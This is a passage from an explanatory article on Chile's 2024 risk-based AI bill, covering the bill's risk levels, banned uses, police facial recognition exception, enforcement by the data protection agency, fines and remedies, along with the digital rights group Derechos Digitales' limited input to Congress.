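# Juan Carlos Lara and Derechos Digitales on Chile's 2024 AI regulation bill

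## Who Juan Carlos Lara and Derechos Digitales are, and what bill they were commenting on

Chile's Congress has been working on a general law on artificial intelligence since 2023. President Gabriel Boric's government sent the main bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024. It sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do, bans the worst uses and imposes duties on the others according to their risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does. The bill was still before Congress in December 2025.

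Derechos Digitales ("Digital Rights"), a Latin American non-profit with Chilean roots, took part in the debate. The Chilean lawyer Juan Carlos Lara is one of its two executive directors. The public record of their input to Congress on this bill consists of one committee appearance in July 2024, and the organisation's annual report does not name the speaker. Lara and his colleagues have said much more about AI in general and about other Chilean bills.

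### The organisation and its co-director

Claudio Ruiz founded Derechos Digitales, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Claudio Ruiz*, and is still secretary of its board. The organisation dates its founding to 2005. In its annual report, *Memoria anual 2024*, Derechos Digitales describes itself as an independent, non-profit Latin American organisation whose mission is to defend human rights in the digital environment through research, public information and work on public policy. Its staff come from more than ten countries, so Chilean legislation is only part of what they do.

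Derechos Digitales' research on AI has mainly examined how governments use it. Since 2019 the group has run a project on AI in Latin American public policy, which by 2024 had produced ten case studies in fields such as employment, education and security, though Jamila Venturini, the other executive director, dated the start of its AI work to 2021 in a piece for EFF, the American digital rights group. This focus on government use differs somewhat from that of the European model, which began as product-safety law and puts most of its duties on the companies that supply AI systems.

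Lara studied law at the University of Chile and took a master's degree at Berkeley, according to the staff page, Derechos Digitales' *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*. He had earlier advised public and private bodies on intellectual property and worked as a research assistant at the University of Chile's centre for information law, according to an undated biography, Necessary and Proportionate's *J. Carlos Lara*. By 2016 he was research and policy manager at Derechos Digitales, the title listed for him as a speaker at a Berlin conference on digital society in re:publica's *J. Carlos Lara*. He and Venturini signed the 2024 annual report as co-executive directors, and he still held the post in August 2026. It is unclear exactly when he took it up between 2016 and 2024.

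Juan Carlos Lara usually publishes as J. Carlos Lara. He is easy to confuse with Paloma Lara-Castro, a Paraguayan lawyer who is the organisation's public policy director, because both have chapters in the group's anniversary volume, Lara, Venturini and Lara-Castro's *Latin America in a Glimpse* (2025). Lara's chapter is about the right to connect freely, and Lara-Castro's is about activism on networks.

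### Regulation by risk, and the European model

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The same technique can fall under different rules depending on its use. For example, a program that ranks job applicants needs much more supervision than one that ranks films. This approach lets lawmakers avoid regulating a whole technology at once and leave harmless uses mostly alone. But its success depends almost entirely on how the drafters classify each use. If they place a use one step too low, the people it affects lose the protection of the higher step.

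The EU AI Act is the best-known law of this kind. Boric's government summarised it as having four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) in the explanatory text for the 2024 bill, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024). The Act forbids some forms of social scoring, where an authority or company rates people by their behaviour, as an unacceptable risk. Software for selecting job applicants is high-risk, so its supplier must document it, test it and provide for human oversight. A chatbot must usually make clear that it is a machine, while a spam filter carries almost no obligations.

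Chile modelled its bill on a European law that nobody had yet enforced. The government described that law as adopted in March 2024, when the European Parliament voted for it, but the member states did not give their final approval until 21 May, two weeks after the Chilean bill reached Congress.

### From a deputies' motion to a government bill

The first Chilean text, file number (*boletín*) 15.869-19, came from members of the Chamber of Deputies. On 26 April 2023 the Chamber referred it to its committee on the future, science, technology, knowledge and innovation (the Future Committee), according to Facultad de Medicina UC's briefing note *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Artificial y Robotica* (2023).

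In *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica* (2023), Lagomarsino and fellow deputies wrote that they had taken the European regulation as their base. They mistakenly described it as a law adopted in 2021, when the European Commission had only proposed it. They defined an AI system as software built with any of three families of technique (machine learning, logic-based methods, statistics), which is the list in the Commission's 2021 proposal. European legislators later dropped that list.

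The 2023 motion went much further than Europe in controlling AI. Anyone who wanted to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile would first have needed permission from a new National AI Commission. The commission would have had 60 days to approve the request, reject it or send it back with comments. A permit would have lasted five years, and any substantial change to the system would have required a new one. The fine for breaking the rules would have been 200 UTM, or about 15,000 US dollars at the time (the UTM is an inflation-adjusted unit in which Chilean law sets fines). Developing or using a system of unacceptable risk would have been punished with prison, in a sentencing range that starts at five years and a day.

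The permit requirement seems unworkable. The bill's definition of AI included ordinary statistical estimation, and a "user" was any person or company that used a system, so on a literal reading a shopkeeper with a sales-forecasting program needed a permit. Seven unpaid commissioners would have handled the applications. They were probably unpaid because, under Chile's constitution, only the President may propose laws that create public services or paid public posts. Deputies who wanted a regulator with staff and a budget needed the government to propose it.

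Meanwhile, both chambers were hearing experts. The Future Committee worked on the subject throughout 2023, starting from the motion. At its 16 October session, for example, María Paz Hermosilla, who directs a public-sector innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, presented *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile* (Hermosilla, 2023). The Senate set up a separate technical working group. Boric's government said it had more than 120 professionals, from philosophers to database engineers, while slides by the science minister, Etcheverry (2024), list more than 100 specialists in five sub-groups. The figure of a hundred experts associated with the bill's history refers to this Senate group and is little evidence of who commented on the deputies' text.

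The government's own bill, Boletín 16.821-19, drew on both efforts and on an assessment of Chile's readiness for AI, which used a UNESCO method and involved more than 300 people. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos gobierno presenta proyecto de ley para regular* (2024), a report on the launch, lists the European rules and principles agreed at UNESCO and the OECD as sources of the text. The drafters described their approach as similar to the European law in their explanatory message. They adopted its four risk levels, renaming the lowest "no evident risk".

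The 2024 bill is recognisably European, but it copies much less than the deputies' 2023 motion did and is lighter on business. Its definition of AI follows the OECD's 2023 definition, which covers systems that infer predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from the information they receive, whatever technique they use. Instead of requiring a permit for everyone, the bill would give operators duties that increase with the risk. It would also let public bodies set up controlled test spaces, where a company that kept to an agreed plan might avoid administrative penalties.

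Congress then merged the two bills. The exact date is uncertain, but a note by Facultad de Medicina UC (2024) shows that they had been joined by 1 August 2024. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, also treat them as a single file with two numbers. After the merger, "the 2024 bill" means the joint text.

### The stages a Chilean bill passes through

A bill begins as either a message from the President or a motion from members of Congress, and with some exceptions it may start in either chamber. Both AI texts started in the Chamber of Deputies, where the bill is in its "first constitutional stage". A committee hears guests and issues a report, and the full chamber votes on whether to legislate on the subject at all. This vote, called approval in general, settles very little about the content, because members debate and amend the individual articles afterwards.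 The President can even file a substitute amendment that replaces the whole text, while the bill keeps its number and place in the queue.

The Senate repeats this process in the second stage. If the senators change the bill, the deputies vote on the changes in a third stage. If the deputies reject any changes, a mixed committee of deputies and senators looks for a compromise. The President then signs the law or returns it with objections. If the bill contains certain kinds of provision, the Constitutional Court must check the text before the President signs it.

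Chile's Constitution requires Congress to consult the Supreme Court on bills that affect the organisation or powers of the courts. The Chamber wrote to the Court about the AI bill on 8 May 2024, the day after the bill arrived. In its opinion, dated 21 June, the Court described the bill as in its first constitutional stage, before committee (Poder Judicial, 2024).

An organisation like Derechos Digitales can most easily get a bill's text changed during the committee phase of the first stage, but a later substitute amendment could make its comments obsolete.

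### What the organisation told Congress

Derechos Digitales' annual report for 2024 has one entry that fits the AI bill, a presentation to the Chamber's Future Committee on 10 July 2024. The entry does not identify the bill, but the web address of the linked notice gives the subject as the risks of ambiguous legislation on artificial intelligence. The committee had both the government's text and the motion before it by then, so the presentation almost certainly concerned one or both. We don't know whether Lara or a colleague gave it, so it is evidence of the organisation's position but cannot count as a statement by Lara.

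The word "ambiguous" in the title suggests that the complaint was about unclear drafting, not about having a law on AI. Unclear wording is especially harmful in a risk-based scheme because companies and officials rely on the categories to know which duties apply. We can't tell from the title alone which articles the speaker had in mind.

No written brief from Derechos Digitales on the AI bill has been found, nor has any record of an appearance at the 2023 hearings on the motion. This doesn't prove much, because the annual report covers only the main activities of its year. The committee's reports would be better evidence, since they list the people it heard.

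Derechos Digitales does write such briefs. Its *Minuta Proyecto de Ley Datos Personales* (2024), dated 12 March 2024, went to the mixed committee that was finishing Chile's new data protection law. The organisation said it had followed that law through the whole legislative process, recommended approving it in general terms, and set out its concerns, beginning with the rule that lets companies process personal data from publicly accessible sources. The data protection law is linked to AI because it created the agency that the government's 2024 AI bill put in charge of enforcement, but the brief is not about that bill, which it predates by two months.

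Two other items could cause the same confusion. In 2025 the organisation spoke in the Chamber of Deputies on a separate bill, about regulating deepfakes, and presented a feminist view of AI's part in gender-based violence (Wahnish 2026, *Memoria anual 2025*). Slides from October 2023 on regulating AI from a human rights perspective also cite a Derechos Digitales publication (Canales 2023, *Regulación de inteligencia artificial con perspectiva de Derechos Humanos*), but María Paz Canales prepared them as legal director of another organisation, Global Partners Digital.

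### What Lara and his colleagues want from AI law

In the foreword to the 2024 annual report, directors Lara and Venturini argue that human rights must be the guiding principle in how people develop, use and regulate digital technologies. "It is not only a matter of managing their risks," they write; the technologies should serve people, not the reverse. They also warn that some regulatory frameworks can legitimise censorship, the criminalisation of protest or structural discrimination rather than widen protection.

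They were writing about Latin America as a whole and did not mention the Chilean bill, but their first point conflicts with the bill's method. A risk-based law regulates a use lightly if it is unlikely to cause harm. Someone who starts from rights will ask whether the use violates a right at all, and a low risk score does not answer that. Boric's government thought it could combine the two approaches. In its message, it discusses fundamental rights and risk-based regulation under a single heading, and it justifies the bans by citing the rights that the banned uses would violate. Whether the two approaches are compatible depends on the bill's articles.

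The warning about legitimising bad practice is the more distinctive of the two, and it applies to any law that bans a technology with exceptions. An exception for the police can give them a clearer legal basis for surveillance than they had before. Lara has also spoken most directly about Chile on the subject of surveillance. In 2025 he spoke to *El Hilo*, a podcast from the makers of *Radio Ambulante*, about AI in Latin American police forces. By Wahnish's account, the episode covered Chile's predictive policing and facial recognition cameras and included a call for robust regulation, so the worry about bad laws is not opposition to regulation itself.

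In 2024 Derechos Digitales published a paper on what AI governance could learn from internet governance. The organisation argued there for a right to "meaningful participation" that goes beyond attending meetings or sending in written comments, a standard that one slot at a committee hearing does little to meet.

No statement by Lara has been found on copying European rules, the most obvious question that the Chilean bill raises. The closest material from Derechos Digitales is about imported technology. Its 2024 edition of *Latin America in a Glimpse* presents community projects as an alternative to "extractivist and colonial" models of AI. The headline of an April 2025 article also quotes the organisation on "data colonialism"; the article is listed on the *Artificial intelligence* page of APC, an international network to which Derechos Digitales belongs. *Artificial Intelligence, Human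 Rights, and Social Justice* (Mendes, 2024) reports on a workshop that the organisation held in Rio de Janeiro with academics and activists from the region. Lara supervised and proofread the report, but it records the participants' discussions.

This is weak evidence that Lara objects to a Chilean law modelled on Europe's. A person can distrust foreign companies' systems and still want the rules that Europe wrote to restrain them. Judging by its title, Derechos Digitales' complaint in July 2024 was that the legislation was ambiguous.

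## How the bill sorts AI systems by risk, and what it bans

In the original text of the 2024 bill, as the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia filed it, Article 5 creates the four risk levels, Article 6 lists the banned uses, and Articles 7 to 12 set duties for high-risk and limited-risk systems. The numbering later changed because the Chamber of Deputies cut the bill from 31 permanent articles to 18 before it went to the Senate.

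### The four levels

Unacceptable-risk systems are incompatible with fundamental rights, and nobody may sell them or put them into service. High-risk systems are autonomous systems or product safety components that could harm the environment or people's health, safety, fundamental rights or consumer rights. Limited-risk systems, such as customer-service chatbots, carry a minor risk of misleading the people they interact with. Every other system has "no evident risk" and only has to respect the general principles of Article 4, such as human oversight and non-discrimination.

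The duty on limited-risk systems is light. Providers and deployers must try to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are exempt unless the public uses them to report offences.

The bill does not cover all AI. The defence ministry would list exempt military systems in a confidential resolution. Research and testing before release are also exempt if they respect fundamental rights, but real-world trials are not. Open-source components are exempt unless a provider markets them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

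The original text has two tests for high risk. Under Article 5, a system is high-risk if it "can" negatively affect one of the protected interests. Article 7 requires a "significant" risk, which depends on how severe, intense, likely and lasting the effects are and on whether they can reach one or more people. A navigation app can send a driver down a dangerous road, so it arguably meets the first test, but it probably fails the second.

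The deputies removed this inconsistency. The version they passed, which Amunátegui and colleagues quote, defines a high-risk use as one with a significant risk of affecting fundamental rights. The definition no longer mentions health, safety, the environment or consumers' rights. Chile's constitution protects life, health and a clean environment as rights, so consumers probably lose the most.

### The list, and who applies it

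The bill specifies the banned uses but leaves the high-risk and limited-risk lists to a regulation from the science ministry. The AI Technical Advisory Council, made up of officials, academics, and industry and civil society representatives, would propose the lists and update them at least every two years. This lets the government add a new kind of system without Congress passing a new law. Amunátegui and colleagues note that the deputies later removed the council from the bill.

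The list of high-risk systems probably matters more than the definition in Article 7, because under Article 30 the regulation names the systems to which the high-risk duties apply. If a clearly dangerous system is missing from the list, those duties would seem not to apply to it until the next update, although a regulator could argue that meeting the definition is enough.

The law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the ministry would have twelve months from publication to issue the list. If the law were published in December, it could apply for most of a year with no listed systems. One transitional clause delays the rules that depend on "the regulation of article 25", but Article 25 sets fines and mentions no regulation. The drafters probably meant Article 30.

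Once the list exists, each company would use it to classify its own systems. Science minister Aisén Etcheverry described this as an alternative to certifying or analysing technologies before they reach the market, according to Semanario Local. No article of the original text spells out the procedure, but it follows because the bill gives duties to operators and contains no approval step. Public bodies would also classify their own systems, because the bill's definitions of provider and deployer include them.

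Self-classification avoids the queue for permits that the deputies' 2023 motion would have created, but it asks a company to make a judgement that could cost it money. Amunátegui and colleagues report a concern from a 2024 expert consultation that firms without the resources to comply will not declare that they use AI. The EU also lets most providers assess their own high-risk systems, but it requires them to enter the systems in a database where others can see what they declared. The 2024 bill has no such register, which makes a wrong classification harder to notice.

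### What a high-risk system must do

Article 8 sets seven requirements. The operator must assess risks throughout the system's life, manage training data in a way that suits the purpose, and keep technical documentation that shows compliance. The system must be able to log security events while it runs. Its workings must be reasonably understandable, trained people must be able to supervise it, and it must be accurate, robust and secure.

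If a system on the market breaks these rules, the operator must immediately switch it off, withdraw it or recall it. Deployers must monitor how high-risk systems perform after release. The data requirement applies only as far as technically possible, and the government may set different standards for smaller companies.

These duties mostly concern good engineering and record-keeping. The original text does not require anyone to assess how a system will affect people's rights before it goes into use. The EU Act requires such an assessment from public bodies that deploy most kinds of high-risk system. A Chilean public body could therefore document a system thoroughly without ever considering whether it should use it.

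### The banned uses

Article 6 of the original text bans seven kinds of system:

| Banned system | Condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Subliminal manipulation that leads people to harm their own health | Exception for authorised therapy with informed consent |
| Exploiting a person's vulnerabilities, such as age or poverty, to change their behaviour | Must cause actual or potential harm |
| Sorting people by sensitive personal data using biometrics | Must lead to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment; exception for therapy |
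| Social scoring based on behaviour, socio-economic level or personal traits | Must lead to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment |
| Real-time remote biometric identification in video of publicly accessible places | Exception for public security bodies and criminal prosecutors |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or security cameras | None |
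| Inferring emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools | None |

Two of these bans are much broader than their headings suggest. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also covers systems that are "harmful and/or affect" people's honour, integrity and free sexual development, especially those of children. The drafters were probably thinking of sexual deepfakes. Read literally, though, the clause would ban any harmful AI system, because the "and/or" means a system only has to be harmful to qualify.

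The social scoring ban has a similar problem. A bank that refuses a loan because of a score based partly on the applicant's socio-economic level has arguably treated that person harmfully. The EU Act limits its ban to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Chilean heading refers to "generic" social scoring, which suggests the drafters wanted a similar limit, but they left it out of the definition.

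Chile's bill restricts emotion recognition more than EU law does. The EU bans it only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Chile's bill would also ban it in criminal justice and at borders.

Drafting problems like these would fit Derechos Digitales' July 2024 complaint about ambiguity, but neither Lara nor the organisation is known to have commented on the four risk levels, self-classification or particular bans.

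### Facial recognition and the police

The biometric ban applies to systems that identify people at a distance, without significant delay, by comparing them with a database. The 2024 text lets public security bodies and prosecutors use these systems to prevent, investigate, detect and punish crimes, to carry out sentences and to guard against threats to public security. This exception covers every offence above a petty infraction. The text requires them to follow the law but not to get a judge's permission.

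So the ban mainly restricts shopping centres, stadiums and other private operators, along with public bodies that have no security role. The police, who are the most likely public users of live facial recognition, could still use it for ordinary crime. The EU Act's exceptions for the police are much narrower. Officers may use the technology only to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

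The exception lifts the ban but does not exempt the police from the duties for high-risk systems, so live facial recognition would still have to meet Article 8 if the ministry put it on the high-risk list.

*Inteligencia artificial biométrica en Chile* (2025), a law thesis at the University of Chile, argues that Chilean law and the AI bill protect people too weakly from live biometric identification, because they lack categorical bans and have weaker safeguards than Europe. It examines the biometric registration of migrants and SITIA, a government programme that applies AI to surveillance cameras. It concludes that the state collects sensitive data in both cases without the necessary safeguards, leaving the courts to react afterwards. The criticism is right about police use, but Europe's ban is not categorical either, and the 2024 bill bans private operators from using live biometric identification.

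It is unclear whether the Chamber kept the exception. Digital Policy Alert's *Chamber of Deputies passed Bill regulating Artificial Intelligence systems, including design requirements* (2025) lists real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces among the prohibited uses in the text of 13 October 2025, and mentions no exception. But it is a one-paragraph summary and could easily have left one out.

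Lara and Venturini's general warning about laws that legitimise abuses fits this exception well, but they were not commenting on Article 6, and neither was Lara in his podcast interview on police AI.

### Two government systems under the bill

Derechos Digitales' case studies include two Chilean systems that show how the categories might work. Alerta Niñez ("Childhood Alert") scores children's risk of harm, and the other system predicts crime for the police, who had deployed it at 58 stations at the time of the study. It is unclear whether either is still in use. The bill names neither, so the classifications below are only one reading of its text.

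The first test for Alerta Niñez is the social scoring ban. The system evaluates people by their personal characteristics and perhaps by their families' circumstances, so whether it is banned depends on whether a high score leads to harmful treatment. An offer of help hardly counts as harmful, but an unwanted investigation of the parents might, and the parents could then argue that the system is illegal.

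If the ban doesn't apply, Alerta Niñez looks high-risk. A wrong score could expose a family to intrusion or leave a child without protection, and the effects could last for years. The public body running it would have to check the training data, keep records, monitor the results and ensure that trained staff could supervise the scores. The data would need particular care because, if they came mostly from families who use public services, they would contain much more about poor households than rich ones, and the model could miss children at risk in rich households.

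The family might still never learn about the score. Article 8 requires the system to be understandable to operators and its "recipients", but the bill does not define "recipient", which could mean the child or the social worker who reads the result. The bill does define "affected person", but Article 8 does not use that term. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine doesn't cover the score either, because it applies to limited-risk systems that people interact with.

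The Chilean bill does not ban crime prediction, whereas the EU Act prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The police system would probably be high-risk under the bill, since its forecasts can affect whom officers stop and search. If officers treat people in the forecast places with more suspicion, the police would have a weak defence in saying that the system forecasts places and doesn't judge individuals.

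As a high-risk system, it would need the same documentation, supervision and monitoring as Alerta Niñez. The most important check would be on the data, because police records show where officers found crime, which depends partly on where they looked. A model trained on those records can keep sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Article 8 would require the police to manage this risk, but they would classify the system themselves, and the security ministry would have a seat on the council that proposes the list.

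### The case for dropping the categories

Carlos Amunátegui, Matías Aránguiz and Alejandro Jara, two law professors and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica, would abolish the risk levels. In their December 2025 paper, they compare a general AI law to a "framework law" for electricity or mathematics. They argue that the danger comes from the context in which AI is used. For example, a customer service chatbot raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability.

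The bill partly accounts for this by classifying uses. The objection is stronger for general-purpose models, which can do thousands of things. Their developers can't know every use in advance, yet Article 8 sets requirements for the design of high-risk systems, and a hospital or school that buys one usually can't change its design. Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026) also note signs that risk levels designed before the spread of generative AI are out of date, in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, a policy report on a July 2026 webinar.

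Under the Universidad Católica proposal, regulators in each sector would adapt their existing rules to AI, starting with consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices. Minimum technical standards for building and training models would apply in every sector. A developer certified as complying with a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed by law to have taken due care. If a system caused harm, the civil courts would decide who pays.

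The paper's proposals could be stricter than the bill for Alerta Niñez. They would require an audit before the state spends money on AI that determines people's rights or assigns social benefits, and would entitle people to an understandable explanation of predictions about them. Both safeguards address government AI, Derechos Digitales' main concern, more directly than the original bill does.

The proposal does much less about policing, which is not among its priority sectors, and crime prediction doesn't assign benefits. The paper argues that existing data protection and anti-discrimination laws already deal with bias, but a model that predicts where crime will occur may process little personal data about the residents it affects.

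The paper acknowledges another weakness of relying on the courts. Digital systems can cause small harms to many people, and often nobody has standing to sue or enough at stake to try. A presumption of due care would make such cases even harder. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a certified company can still produce a discriminatory system.

Chile's experience with sectoral rules is mixed. At the webinar, Danielle Zaror of the University of Chile said that businesses had widely followed a 2022 consumer agency circular on chatbots, dynamic prices and manipulative design. But a law from the same year let labour inspectors review the algorithms of delivery and transport platforms, and Zaror knew of no inspection that had done so. The Council for Transparency found that the state was assigning some social benefits by algorithm without people knowing or being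 able to complain. That discovery led to ways for people to appeal and get an explanation, without a general AI law.

Sectoral rules therefore seem to work when an active regulator already covers the field, but they are a poor substitute for the bans. The Universidad Católica paper proposes removing the bill's offences and penalties along with the categories, and it doesn't identify which sectoral law would then prohibit social scoring or the scraping of facial images. Congress could keep a short list of bans and still drop the high-risk level. This distinction also matters for the government's 2026 plan to remove the categories.

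## Who enforces the bill, and what an affected person can do

The text that the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia filed in May 2024 assigns three bodies to apply the law. The science ministry writes the detailed rules, the AI Technical Advisory Council advises the minister, and the Personal Data Protection Agency investigates and imposes fines. The Agency matters most to anyone with a complaint, but as of late November 2026 Chile had not yet set it up.

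### The ministry and its advisers

The ministry's regulation lists the high-risk and limited-risk systems and sets the minimum an operator must do to comply, so the ministry decides how much testing or documentation is enough. Because the high-risk duties apply to listed systems, the minister also largely decides what the Agency can police. A government could shield one of its own systems by leaving it off the list.

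The science minister or a delegate chairs the Council. Eight of the other fifteen seats go to officials from the security, foreign, defence and economy ministries, the digital government and telecommunications offices, the national cybersecurity agency and the Personal Data Protection Agency. Three go to academics, two to the technology industry and two to civil society, and the science minister picks these seven members for two-year terms. No member receives a fee, which is harder for a small non-profit's representative than for a company's.

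The Council's proposals do not bind the minister, and no article requires the minister to publish them or explain a departure from them. Nine members make a quorum, a majority of those present decides, and the chair breaks ties. If the chair counts as a member, the officials could meet and vote without any outsiders. When the deputies later removed the Council, civil society lost a way to advise the minister but very little power over decisions.

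### An enforcer that does not exist yet

The government chose the Agency because AI systems depend on data. This reasoning is only partly convincing, since the bill also covers harms that have little to do with personal data, such as those caused by a faulty safety component in a machine. At the time, Congress was still debating the law that would create the Agency.

On paper the Agency has strong investigative powers. It can demand any information it needs from an operator and summon managers, advisers, employees and anyone else who knows the facts. But the bill gives it no express power to suspend a system during an investigation. The science ministry's budget would cover the law's first year, with help from the Treasury if necessary, and the bill sets aside no money specifically for the Agency.

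Law 21.719, the data protection law, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and the Agency was due to be running by 1 June. Marusic (2026), in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, reported in August that the June deadline had passed without an Agency and that associations of large companies wanted a delay for that reason. According to Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026), Marcelo Drago, a former president of Chile's Council for Transparency, would have accepted a delay of six months at most, and only to set up the Agency.

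Congress gave the companies most of what they wanted. In October a Senate committee backed a delay to December 2027 and an increase in the Agency's governing council from three members to five, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The president would name the council members with the Senate's agreement. The final date is instead October 2027. The Chamber's vote in November left the postponement ready to become law and provided for the council members to be appointed early, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). Two days later an opinion column in El Mostrador, *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), still listed appointing the council and setting up the Agency as unfinished.

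It is unclear whether the government published the postponement before 1 December, when the data protection law would otherwise have taken effect. Either way, if Congress had passed the AI bill by then, nobody could have enforced it.

### One complaint, from filing to fine

If a shopping centre compares the face of everyone who enters with a database of suspected shoplifters, a customer can complain to the Agency, because the bill bans private operators from doing this. The Agency opens a file, puts an official in charge and sends the shopping centre a statement of charges setting out the facts and the rules it has allegedly broken. The shopping centre has fifteen working days to reply. If the two sides dispute important facts, the Agency can open a ten-day period for evidence. It must then answer every argument in a reasoned decision, and the whole procedure may not take longer than six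 months.

The bill doesn't define a role for the customer after she files a complaint. It requires the Agency to accept relevant evidence that the operator proposes, but doesn't mention evidence from the customer. Chile's general law on administrative procedure may still let her take part as an interested party.

The bill has three levels of fine. The conversions use December 2026 values of 72,802 pesos per UTM and 1,027.82 pesos per dollar.

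| Infringement | Highest fine | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling people that they are dealing with a limited-risk system | 5,000 UTM | 364 million pesos (US$354,000) |
| Breaking the Article 8 requirements for a high-risk system | 10,000 UTM | 728 million pesos (US$708,000) |
| Putting into service or using a banned system | 20,000 UTM | 1.46 billion pesos (US$1.4 million) |

Within these limits, the Agency considers how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and how badly, the operator's size and annual sales, and what the operator did to limit the damage and cooperate.

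The EU AI Act caps fines for banned uses at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed amount alone is more than 25 times Chile's maximum of US$1.4 million. For a company with sales of 10 billion euros, the European cap rises to 700 million euros, while Chile's stays the same. A global technology company could treat a US$1.4 million fine as a cost of doing business, though it would hurt a Chilean retailer.

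In its March 2024 brief on the data protection bill, Derechos Digitales warned that a fine that could close a small firm might be a marginal expense for a multinational. It asked Congress to keep the deputies' proposal for maximum fines that take account of a company's income. The objection applies equally to the AI bill, but it is unclear what Lara thinks of that bill's fines.

The list of infringements also leaves out breaches of the duties to withdraw a high-risk system that breaks the rules, to monitor it after release and to warn people about a serious incident. An operator who ignored these duties would be breaking the law, but the Agency would struggle to say which fine applied.

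### Companies outside Chile

The bill covers foreign providers and deployers when people in Chile use their systems' output. It defines an "authorised representative", a person in Chile who takes on a provider's obligations, but no article requires a foreign company to appoint one. The Agency could therefore email charges to a foreign company and have nobody in Chile to pursue.

In its 2024 brief, Derechos Digitales wanted the data protection law to require such a representative, so that people would know where to send requests and authorities could enforce their decisions. Its staff members Mantilla and Camacho (2026) returned to the problem in *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, a submission to the Organization of American States' Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression dated 2 March 2026. They write that when Brazilian authorities wanted the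 social network X to stop its Grok model from producing sexual deepfakes, X argued that its Brazilian company had no legal connection with the network. They predict similar trouble for the region's future AI laws.

A country's size seems to matter too. In 2024 Brazil's data protection authority suspended a Meta privacy policy until the company promised users a way to refuse it. Colombia has a similar law, but Meta made no such offer there. Chile is a much smaller market than either, so a representative and a higher fine would help but might not be enough.

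### Appeals, and the Supreme Court's view

The shopping centre has fifteen working days to challenge the decision in the Court of Appeals that covers its legal address. The customer could probably do the same if the Agency rejected her complaint, because Article 27 lets anyone harmed by an unlawful final decision challenge it. The court can suspend the decision if carrying it out might cause irreparable damage. It asks the Agency for a report within ten working days, may take evidence, and gives the case priority. It can then confirm, cancel or change the fine. The losing side has ten more working days to appeal to the Supreme Court, which rules without hearing oral argument.

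The Supreme Court broadly approved of this design in its June 2024 report, published by Poder Judicial, though it would prefer specialised administrative courts. Chile has around 100 procedures for challenging official decisions, each with its own rules. Until specialised courts exist, the judges want those rules to be uniform, and Article 27 mostly follows their model.

The judges wanted claimants to be able to choose whether to file where the authority took the decision, where the decision had its effects or where the property in question is. They also wanted claimants to get a chance to fix a defective filing before the court throws it out. Most importantly, they wanted Congress to specify what kind of appeal reaches the Supreme Court. They preferred cassation, which deals with errors of law and procedure, to a second full appeal. These changes are procedural, and the Chamber had asked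 only about Article 27, so the report does not endorse the bill's wider protections.

### What an affected person gets

If a company rejects a job applicant because of a program's score, she first has to find out that the score was the reason. The bill's transparency principle comes closest to helping her. Under it, people should know that they are dealing with AI when this would help them make decisions about their rights, and should learn "where appropriate" how the system reached its result. But the bill sets no procedure for requesting an explanation, no deadline for giving one and no specific fine for refusing.

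She has no right to a human review either. High-risk systems must be designed so that trained people can supervise them, but nobody has to reopen her case. Mantilla and Camacho illustrate the problem with Brazil's emergency payments during the pandemic. An automated process chose the recipients without human supervision, and people it excluded had to go to court because they had no administrative appeal.

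The data protection law would fill much of this gap. It lets people object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions, and provides for an explanation and human intervention. The delay to October 2027 therefore hurts people subject to AI decisions, even if Congress never passes an AI law.

The AI bill has a separate rule for serious incidents, which include deaths, major failures of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Anyone may report one to the Agency, which then informs the operator so that it can notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident. One weakness is that an operator that discovers its own incident may report it to the Agency but doesn't have to. The EU Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities.

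To get compensation, the applicant would have to sue. Article 28 lets a court order the operator to stop the harmful conduct, pay damages, take steps to prevent a repeat and publish the judgment in a newspaper at its own expense. Companies in the bill's controlled test spaces can avoid fines but can still be held liable. The case would follow Chile's summary procedure, which the Supreme Court welcomed as faster.

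Even with a fast procedure, the claim would be hard to prove. The government described it as based on fault, and the Supreme Court read Article 28 as presupposing the usual conditions of civil liability. The applicant would therefore have to show that the operator was at fault and that the system caused her loss, usually without access to the system. The bill does not shift the burden of proof or require the operator to disclose evidence to her. Article 23 also requires everyone who applies the law to protect trade secrets, including source code.

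Two cases in the 2026 submission suggest how much secrecy can hinder a claimant. A Buenos Aires court suspended the city's facial recognition system pending an audit, which had still not taken place because of the developer's trade secrets. In Colombia, the non-profit Dejusticia litigated for almost five years before it won access to the source code of a government Covid app. Mantilla and Camacho conclude that existing legal remedies can work but are often slow. This supports a right to disclosure more than a new kind of lawsuit.

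### When the state runs the system

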